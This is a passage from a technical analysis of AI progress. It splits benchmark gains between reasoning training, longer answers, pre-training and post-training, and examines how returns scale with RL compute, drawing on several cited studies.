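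Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough split between the gains from training and from longer answers, because the same parameters can run with or without extended thinking. Ho and Berg counted the CEG from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the contribution of training. They then divided the CEG with extended thinking by this figure to get the contribution of longer answers. The two contributions were roughly equal. Since they multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would mean about 3.2-fold from each.

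However, 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. So the 3.2 that Ho and Berg credit to training includes some benefit from longer answers. If, as their figures imply, 10 to 20 times as many tokens are worth a factor of 3.2, then at the same rate 2 to 3 times as many are worth between 1.3 and 1.7. Dividing 3.2 by these numbers leaves about 1.8 to 2.4 for training at equal answer length, or 26% to 38% of the whole gain on a logarithmic scale.

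In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord corrected for answer length directly in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, using the same pair of models and Epoch AI's data. He plotted scores against the logarithm of the number of output tokens and drew a line through the points for 3.7 Sonnet. The vertical distance from 3.5 Sonnet up to this line is the gain from training at equal answer length. The rest of the gain, measured along the line, comes from longer answers, which were up to about 30 times as long on MATH.

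| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the gain came from inference compute. He acknowledges that a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, which affects Mock AIME most, but says training's share would still be the smaller one with any sigmoid. He adds that reasoning training's share would be even smaller if 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements. His estimates of training's share (18%, 37% and 8%) overlap with the 26% to 38% above, though he splits percentage points rather than compute. Most of the disagreement with Ho and Berg thus comes from how each side counts the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes without extended thinking.

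The straight line may not suit every kind of test. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found one large rise in scores when reasoning was switched on and then a long, shallow plateau. It also shows that a token budget is a poor guide to how many tokens a model uses. At the medium setting, models used between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, 7% to 20% of what they were allowed. Ord's plots avoid this error because they use the number of tokens the models wrote, but a line through a few settings of one model could still miss a sudden jump in scores.

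A rule of thumb gives even more weight to length. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* reports that two outside estimates agree that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute to match the benefit of 100 times more training compute. By this rule, answers 30 times as long give the same benefit as 30^(2/3), or about 10, times the training compute, so length alone would account for the entire CEG. The rule is too rough to support that conclusion, and Ord's own plots contradict it by showing some gain at equal length. But the rule does show that a CEG of 10 isn't surprising for a model that writes 30 times as much.

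All these splits lack a measurement of how well the original model, 3.5 Sonnet, would do with 30 times as many tokens. On MATH, training added 6 points at the original length, and longer answers then added 28. Suppose 3.5 Sonnet would have gained only 4 points from the extra tokens because it hadn't been trained to use them. Adding length first and training second would then give 4 points to length and 30 to training, and the share from longer answers would fall from 82% to 12%. Both orders are valid, but they give different shares because 24 of the 34 points require both the training and the extra tokens, so no split can assign those points to one alone.

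The 4 points are invented, and the real number could be higher. Models without reasoning training can use extra inference compute in other ways, such as the verification method in Davidson and colleagues' survey. Ord himself says RL made the longer reasoning useful. His figures support the claim that most of the gain requires long answers every time someone uses the model, but they don't show that a developer could have had most of it without reasoning training.

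### Equal length, equal cost or best performance

The size of the CEG depends on how much each model may spend on an answer. METR (2026) plots each model's score against its spending, which can be measured in money, tokens or time. An evaluator can compare two models' scores at the same spending, the scores at which their curves level off, or the spending each needs to reach the same score. METR sees some reason to believe that new models can reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any level of spending. A single number would not fully describe such an improvement, though it would if a new model simply did everything the old one did with a tenth of the spending.

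Suppose the reasoning model in the invented pair from earlier needs 30 times as many tokens as the non-reasoning model to score 73%, and scores only 38% when limited to the same number of tokens. With a slope of 2, its CEG is 10 at full length and 1.8 at equal length. A comparison at best performance should also let the non-reasoning model use its tokens well, for example by taking a majority vote among many answers. If that raises its score from 27% to 32%, the CEG falls from 10 to about 7.5.

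A CEG leaves out inference compute, so it does not compare models at equal total compute. Suppose pre-training a non-reasoning model takes 100 units of compute, and answering questions over its lifetime takes another 100. Reasoning training adds 1 unit and makes each answer 30 times as long, which is close to Ord's estimate for the first reasoning models. The reasoning model then takes 101 + 3,000 = 3,101 units in total, compared with 200 for the non-reasoning model.

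With a CEG of 10, the developer could get the same score from a non-reasoning model with 1,000 units of pre-training. If parameters and data grow together, this model has about √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters as the reasoning model, so each token takes 3.2 times as much compute to produce. The total is 1,000 units for pre-training plus 316 for answering questions, or 1,316, which is less than half of what the reasoning model takes. If people ask only a tenth as many questions, the totals become 401 units for the reasoning model and 1,032 for the larger one, so reasoning training cuts total compute by a factor of 2.6. With the same CEG of 10, reasoning training can therefore save compute or use more of it, depending on how much people use the model.

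In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on a similar trade-off. They had a large Qwen3 model answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters) on one set of answers or the other. At equal size, the models trained on reasoning answers did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning answers scored 55.4%, compared with 53.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the short, non-reasoning answers.

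The result mostly reversed at equal compute, because the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long and took far more compute to train on. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Wrong answers were also 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, so longer answers weren't always better.

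The CEG of reasoning training could still be above 1, because Boizard and colleagues count the compute for fine-tuning and answering but not for pre-training. Larger models take more compute to pre-train, so counting it would make the small reasoning models look better. The experiment also uses distillation, so it doesn't show how RL would compare. It does show, with known compute, that a reasoning model can clearly outperform a non-reasoning model of the same size but do worse than one that uses the same compute for fine-tuning and answering.

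The token budget still affects results for more recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, though the margin of error was nearly as large because there were only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

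The newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark the team analysed, and solved them more consistently on nearly all. They saved tokens less regularly, with no clear saving on the tasks they could solve in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the gain between generations. All six models used reasoning, so these results help show how to compare models but don't measure the original gain from reasoning training.

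### Do longer answers stay expensive?

Ord's split matters to developers because they pay for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. He estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1.01 times as much compute to train as their predecessors, but 30 times as much to run when reaching the scores that developers advertised. He also argues that adding RL compute brings much lower returns than adding inference compute.

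A reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that RL unlocks harder tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but disputes that the cost will last. Very roughly, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or about 5 a year.

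Developers can bring the cost down by distilling a large model's reasoning into a smaller one, training models to reason more concisely, and running them on better chips. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models. Epoch AI doesn't dispute Ord's split of the original gain. Both can be right, since a gain can depend on long answers when it first appears and become cheap a year or two later.

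*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence. It combines benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and also finds that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition between providers, it attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

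They then measured how fast scores rose with the price of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, this lowered the yearly rise among the most cost-effective models from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale, so about half the progress accompanied higher spending. On Mock AIME, it lowered the rise only from 2.6 to 2.2. This looks like the opposite of Ord's result, in which longer answers account for 92% of the gain on Mock AIME and only 63% on GPQA Diamond.

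The two analyses measure different things, though. Ord counts the tokens used by two models released a few months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues track dollar costs across the whole market for a year and a half. In their data, a model that writes ten times as much at a tenth of the price per token costs the same. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may have improved maths and programming in ways that don't directly raise inference costs. That would also fit the idea that developers at first needed long answers to reach high maths scores, then found cheaper ways to get them.

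A CEG at best performance would not include these later savings, because it counts only training compute. If a new model matches an old one's best score with an eighth of the tokens, the CEG at equal length goes up but the CEG at best performance stays the same.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Ho and Berg's calculation on models from 2026, and it would be harder now. Epoch AI lists only reasoning models among those that set a record on its general capabilities index between June 2025 and April 2026, so the leading models have few obvious non-reasoning counterparts to compare them with. Turning off a model's reasoning doesn't create one, because reasoning training has already changed the model's parameters.

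The closest thing to a follow-up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares trends instead of pairs. It fits several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tests how well each curve predicts later models. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on three of the four measures: the general index, a maths index and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as non-reasoning models.

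The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL training at that kind of task. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about maths and programming, where programs can check the answers.

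If the faster trend is real, a CEG from the first reasoning models captures the initial jump but not the faster improvement that followed. The trends don't show how much of either came from training, because developers began to use more RL, more inference compute and explicit reasoning tokens within the same few months, and Epoch AI's analysis doesn't separate their effects. Its results are also in index points and task lengths, not training compute, so they don't provide a new CEG to compare with the factor of 10.

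## Can comparing models before and after post-training separate the two gains?

Ho and Berg compared models two at a time and had to guess which ones shared a base. Other researchers have used thousands of models at once, or given every model the same extra training before testing it. Outsiders can use all of these methods because none requires a figure for post-training compute. But without that figure, the methods can't show whether post-training became more efficient or developers did more of it. At best, they show how much of an improvement came from post-training of any kind and how much from the base model.

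### Base models and the best models built on them

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so one base model may have hundreds of post-trained versions. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use these versions to estimate how well a model can do after post-training, given the compute used to train its base model. They took about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025, and tested about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026.

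They plot each model's benchmark score against its base model's pre-training compute, then fit a curve near the top of the cloud of points:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz), where z = log₁₀(pre-training compute)

Here σ is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts at a score of y₀ and can rise by at most L, and β sets how steeply it rises. It follows the 0.98 quantile, so 98% of the models at each level of compute should score below it. The fitting procedure therefore penalises a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below.

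Zhang and colleagues avoid using the single best model because one odd result could move the curve. Their example is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name. It scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 48% on hard maths problems, while the next-best models on the same base reached 36% and 8%. They don't try to establish the cause, but note that an isolated high score can come from leaked test questions and that a generally useful improvement usually appears in several teams' models.

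The table gives the gain over official base models and the curve's value at 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the pre-training compute of Olmo 3 32B.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reachable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Large |
| MATH level 5 | Competition maths | 53.9% | Large |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Much smaller |
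| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Much smaller |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 42.4% | Much smaller |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56.3% | Much smaller |

Across the range of compute in the data, base models lie close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval. It makes sense that the gap is small for knowledge, which a model mostly picks up in pre-training, and large for following instructions, which base models have had little practice at.

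To test whether the curve shifts over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH, where newer models exceeded the old curve too often; IFEval showed a smaller shift. Among models released after the leaderboard closed, the MATH curve rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower compute.

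In a separate fit based on model size and date, the reachable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the reachable MMLU-Pro score rises only from 15% to 52%. The 53.9% in the table comes from a fit that pools the periods. Since training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that figure is probably far out of date for maths.

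But a rising curve doesn't show that post-training improved, because newer models on the leaderboard often have newer base models too. A base trained on more maths could raise the curve even if everyone fine-tuned it the same way as before. Looking only at new models built on old bases would be more informative, since a better base can't explain their gains. Zhang and colleagues plot later models in two groups, those with base models from families already on the leaderboard and those with new ones, but they don't estimate how far each group moved.

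### Reading the gap as compute

Zhang and colleagues report the gap between base and post-trained models in points, the vertical distance on their graph. One could also estimate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) by measuring the horizontal distance from the post-trained score rightwards to the base-model curve. This is an inference from their graph, not a result they report.

If the two curves differ only in a, one is a shifted copy of the other, and the gain is the same at every scale:

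CEG = 10^((a after post-training − a before) / β)

Suppose that at 10²⁴ FLOP a base model scores 20% on a maths test (a logit of about −1.4) and the best post-trained models score 50% (a logit of 0). If the logit of a base model's score rises by 1.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, the CEG is 10. On a knowledge test, suppose the scores are 50% and 53%, and the logit rises by only 0.3 per tenfold increase. The gap is just 3 points, or about 0.12 in logits, but the CEG is 10^(0.12/0.3), or about 2.5. So a base model can score close to the best post-trained models and still need far more compute to match them.

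The calculation fails if the base-model curve levels off below the post-trained score, because then no amount of pre-training compute would bring a base model up to that score. It is also unreliable if base scores don't rise steadily. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than models with less, while the top post-trained scores rose much more consistently. Among the mostly closed frontier models that Epoch AI tests, scores on MATH level 5 and Mock AIME did not rise with pre-training compute, though scores on GPQA Diamond did. Pre-training compute is therefore the least useful measure in maths, where post-training seems to matter most.

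The two curves aren't quite comparable either. The leaderboard data includes 633 models built on Llama 3 8B, and the post-trained curve follows the best models from such groups, so some of the gap comes from luck and repeated attempts. Developers probably also distilled some of those models from larger ones, and the horizontal axis doesn't include the larger models' training compute.

### Splitting METR's time horizon in two

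A different approach is to assume a formula for how the two gains combine and fit it to past results. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, do this with METR's time horizon. They use the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their formula is

horizon = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d) × t)

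where d is the release date and t is 1 if the model has reasoning training and uses it, and 0 otherwise. The functions b and r stand for base capability and reasoning capability. Each is a sigmoid in the release date:

b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂) and r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. If γ₂ × r(d) is 3 on some date, reasoning makes the horizon four times as long. A base model with a 10-minute horizon then gains 30 minutes, and one with a 60-minute horizon gains 180 minutes.

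A sigmoid grows fastest at its turning point and then slows down. Ge and colleagues estimate that base capability passed its turning point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning capability would reach its own on 6 June 2026. They conclude that progress may soon level off unless a new breakthrough arrives. They offer this as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential trend and say they aren't trying to make a rigorous forecast. The levelling off follows from their formula, because the product of two quantities with ceilings also has a ceiling, and the data determine only when it happens.

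Ge and colleagues separate reasoning training from everything else. They count ordinary post-training, such as instruction tuning, as part of base capability, so their split doesn't separate pre-training from post-training. Even the split they make depends on very few models. The last model in the sample that clearly has no reasoning training is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Almost everything later is a reasoning model, with the possible exception of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run either way. The estimated turning point for base capability comes a month after that October model. From then on, the data mostly show the product of base capability and the gain from reasoning training, and a different split between them could have given a similar product.

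The growth curve has six parameters fitted to 15 models, while METR's exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also fitted one ordinary sigmoid to the horizons, with no split. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the two-part formula and 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that the comparison is unfair because they fitted the curves in different ways, and only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise this error. Still, these errors are no reason to think that the data require two parts.

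METR's later figures contradict the single sigmoid. The sigmoid's turning point was 6 June 2025. A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so the horizon could at most double after that date. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put GPT-5, released two months after the turning point, at 214 minutes. Twice that is about 7 hours. METR has since put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The comparison is approximate because Ge and colleagues used METR's older task set. METR also made a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent values by up to 20%. Neither the different task set nor the correction seems large enough to explain values so far above 7 hours.

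The two-part formula is harder to test. Until about July 2026, its projection is similar to METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from GPT-5, that trend also gives 428 minutes by March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. Growth was faster than either projection, but the formula predicts the slowdown in reasoning later, so it could still happen. METR may not be able to detect it with its current tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

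### Giving every model the same training first

Researchers can train all the models in the same way and see which differences remain, instead of fitting a formula. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed this because developers increasingly use knowledge of the tests in training. They might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data, for example. This is different from training on leaked test questions, and the paper doesn't treat it as cheating. But it makes models hard to compare, since one may simply have had more practice with the format.

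Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. Without this adjustment, newer models had seemed to make better use of their pre-training compute than older ones on MMLU, an older knowledge test. With it, old and new models followed the same scaling law. Expressed as a CEG, the newer models' lead would have fallen to about 1.

That result covers one benchmark and models from 2024 and earlier, but the method is useful more generally. Giving every model the same final training should reduce the differences caused by that stage, so the remaining differences should mostly reflect the base models. However, the adjustment also removes some real progress. If a developer gets a higher score from the same compute by choosing better practice data, that counts as software progress under the usual definition, even if an older model could have gained as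 much from the same data.

The results also depend on which data researchers use for the adjustment. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

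They therefore replaced fine-tuning with RL on the benchmark's own questions. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then attempts the other questions many times, and RL rewards whichever answer it gives most often, so this step never uses the correct answers. With this method, changing the first question altered accuracy by less than a point. In a separate check, models did about as well on questions they hadn't trained on, which suggests they weren't just adapting to particular questions.

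Wang and Heckel applied this to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In those teams' published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model was given the same RL training, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model overtook several of the others. Llama models showed a similar pattern. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning and kept a consistent lead.

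They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This goes somewhat too far, because the adjustment is itself post-training, so the adjusted model is no longer a base model. The experiment does show that a simple round of RL can replace most of what more elaborate recipes add to this maths model. The recipes overlap heavily, as Davidson and colleagues suspected of post-training methods in general. But this doesn't mean that post-training as a whole added little, since the base model improved a great deal when it received some.

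### Releases that share a base model

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, but they can look for successive releases built on the same base model. If the base stays fixed, better pre-training can't explain the improvement. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. It attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training and growing RL compute alone.

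If this is right, it is strong evidence that post-training can produce large gains without a new base model. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and outside accounts disagree. Ho and Berg, for example, thought OpenAI may have built o3 on the later GPT-4.1.

Models described as sharing the same base may also differ in more than their post-training. Kourabi and Patel explain that when an OpenAI model has more recent knowledge than its predecessor, OpenAI has continued to train the existing model on new text, which they call mid-training. They say Meta used a trillion tokens for this stage in a recent model, and they expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion. For comparison, the whole of pre-training for Olmo 3 32B took about 5.5 trillion. If their estimate is correct, the further-trained model is hardly the same base, and post-training can't account for all of the improvement.

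### Base models that have already learned to reason

Every before-and-after comparison attributes the base model's score to pre-training, but mid-training may already have taught the model some of the skills that earlier models learned in post-training.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Base models do badly in ordinary agent software, which is built for models that can follow instructions in a chat. Qin and colleagues instead present the task as a log of thoughts, commands and results for the base model to continue, with the first three steps taken from another model's attempt.

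The developers tested an in-house model at several points in its pre-training. At the end of the second stage, it fixed 10.15% of the bugs on a single attempt. In the third stage, they added data resembling records of agents at work and increased the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, after which it fixed 27.30%. Two further stages raised this to only 30.65%. Because the data and the text length changed together, their effects can't be separated, but the model gained about 17 percentage points in the third stage, before any post-training.

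A comparison that starts at the end of pre-training would attribute all 17 points to the base model. Kourabi and Patel report that developers also save a model's attempts during RL and use them in the mid-training of later models. One year's post-training can therefore improve the next year's base model, and that gain then looks like better pre-training.

Developers can prepare a base model for a test without any such records. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks ordinary pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a small classifier to recognise the closest matches, and by default keeps only the top 10% of the tokens. A base model trained on those tokens has had no post-training, but its data was chosen to match particular tasks.

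A base model's score can depend heavily on the output format it has to use. On a sample of 100 bugs, Qin and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-35B fixed 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% in the format they eventually chose. The post-trained version fixed 49% of the full set in a standard agent. Post-training therefore seems to add about 45 or about 16 percentage points, depending on the base model's format. These figures are rough because the samples and software differ. The choice of format may also affect METR's before-and-after test of GPT-4.

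The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues more broadly that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, dividing the gains by training stage may be the wrong approach. A good set of worked maths solutions can improve a model in mid-training, in supervised fine-tuning or as a source of problems for RL. Whichever stage the developer uses it in, the improvement comes from having better data.

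Millidge's argument applies best to supervised fine-tuning and distillation, where the model learns from existing text by much the same method as in pre-training. The stages aren't interchangeable, though, because in RL the model learns from the results of its own new attempts, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

### When each gain depends on the other

Even with a perfectly clear boundary between the stages, the order of the changes can affect the split, as it did with reasoning training and longer answers. Suppose a developer has an old and a new base model and an old and a new post-training recipe, and tests all four combinations:

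| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20 | 40 |
| New base model | 30 | 70 |

The score rises by 50 points in total. If the developer changes post-training first, that change adds 20 points, and the new base model then adds 30. If the developer changes the base model first, that change adds 10 points, and the new post-training then adds 40. Post-training therefore accounts for 40% or 80% of the gain, depending on which change comes first.

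The new base alone would add 10 points and the new recipe alone would add 20, for a total of 30. The other 20 points appear only when the two are combined. This could happen if the new base had learned some advanced maths that the old recipe couldn't bring out, while the old base had learned too little of it for the new recipe to help much. Splitting the 20 points evenly would credit post-training with 30 points and the base with 20, but an even split is a convention.

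Converting the gains to compute doesn't remove the problem. If the logit rises by 2 with each tenfold increase in compute, the new post-training has a CEG of 3.1 on the old base and 7.0 on the new one. The new base contributes a factor of 4.2 with the new post-training and 1.9 with the old. The total is about 13 whichever upgrade is counted first, but the share attributed to post-training depends on the order.

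The methods above compare different cells of this table. Giving two base models the same post-training compares two cells in one column, so the measured gain from the new base is 10 points under the old recipe and 30 under the new one. Following several releases on one base compares two cells in one row, so the measured gain from post-training is 20 points on the old base and 40 on the new one. Two studies could use these methods correctly and still disagree about which improvement mattered more.

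Real data show some sign of this kind of dependence. Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones on MUSR, but did clearly better after post-training. Someone who tested only the base models would conclude that the extra size didn't help on this task. Maths scores rose mainly among models with the most pre-training compute, which fits the same pattern, although those models may also have had better data or more post-training.

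For open models, researchers could fill in all four cells by applying both the old and the new post-training recipes to both the old and the new base models. For closed models, outsiders usually see only the old and new releases, which are the 20 and the 70 in this example.

### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a base model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or makes it more likely to use methods it already had. Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by letting models attempt each problem many times. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

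Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts, and RL raises this to 60%. If each model gets 100 attempts, the base model has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two models look much more alike. If RL had taught the model something entirely new, the base model should have failed in all 100.

Yue and colleagues compared base and RL-trained models across several families, sizes and RL algorithms. They report that the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models were already present in the base models. For some problems, the base model could still find a correct path that the RL-trained model had lost. On this view, RL makes a good attempt more likely but can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), subtitled "Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think", takes a similar view of base models.

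In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia ran RL for much longer than usual and got a different result. Their model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many times it tried. Both findings can be true if short RL runs mostly draw out existing abilities and long runs sometimes add new ones.

The measure is also questionable because some tests are easy to pass by luck. Answers on the AIME maths exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts. And a correct attempt among hundreds of wrong ones is of little use unless something can identify it. Software tests can often do this for code, but many other tasks have no such check.

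Qin and colleagues' results on software bugs are harder to explain by lucky guesses, and they differ between models. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B fixed 56% of the bugs at least once in eight attempts, more than the 49% its post-trained version fixed in one. The base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 fixed 59% in eight attempts, compared with 74% for its post-trained version in one. More attempts might have closed that gap, though each doubling added less than the last (8.8, 7.3 and then 5.6 points). The post-trained versions of both models were about twice as likely to revise their work properly after a failed test. The base models could already do this some of the time, so post-training seems more to have made an existing skill reliable than to have added a new one.

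A CEG based on single attempts measures only how much the score improved, so it is the same whether RL draws out abilities the base model already has or adds new ones. The distinction matters more for predicting future gains. If RL mostly draws out existing abilities, its gains should run out unless developers also improve the base model. If it adds abilities, more RL could keep improving the same base model for longer. Researchers can test this by plotting performance against RL compute.

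## How much capability does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

A plot of performance against RL compute also helps show whether a model improved because of a better RL method or simply more RL. To tell, one needs to know how much the extra RL compute alone would have raised the score.

Suppose a new model scores 12 points higher than an old one built on the same base, and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 6 points when the method stays the same. The improvement is equivalent to using 10^(12/6) = 100 times as much RL compute. If the developer used 10 times as much, the better method accounts for the other factor of 10, and if it used 100 times as much, the method didn't improve. But if a tenfold increase adds only 4 points, the improvement is equivalent to 1,000 times as much RL compute, and the method accounts for a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

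These factors are savings in RL compute, not compute-equivalent gains (CEGs).

### A curve for RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to measure these returns. They took a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, and ran RL on a set of about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the share of correct attempts gave its pass rate. They then fitted a sigmoid to the pass rates:

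R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B is 1.92 for ScaleRL, the paper's main recipe, so going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes about 10 times as much compute (81^(1/1.92)).

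The team tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

To see whether early training predicts later results, they fitted the curve to the first half of the longest run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores behave differently. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and scores in the second half of the run stayed close to it. They ran a similar test on Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family, using a fit up to 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 45,000. The ceilings from three repeats of ScaleRL varied by at most 1.5 points, so the team treats differences of less than 2 points as noise.

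The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 100% for the longest run when fitted to the same data as the sigmoid. Excluding the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 74%, while the sigmoid's ceiling stayed at 64.5%.

This is good evidence that a developer can predict the rest of a stable run. However, the tests extend the curve only two- or threefold, on problems from the same collection as the training problems. They provide little evidence about the effect of a hundredfold increase.

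### Which choices raised the ceiling

Two changes to the baseline recipe raised the ceiling by a lot. One was a new loss function, the formula that turns the scores for each attempt into changes to the model. The other was higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch, and the extra precision reduces it.

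With ScaleRL, allowing about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. Increasing the batch size (the number of attempts behind each update) from 768 to 2,048 also brought it to 64.5%. Both changes slowed learning at first, so a short trial would have favoured the settings with the lower ceiling. Scout reached 71%.

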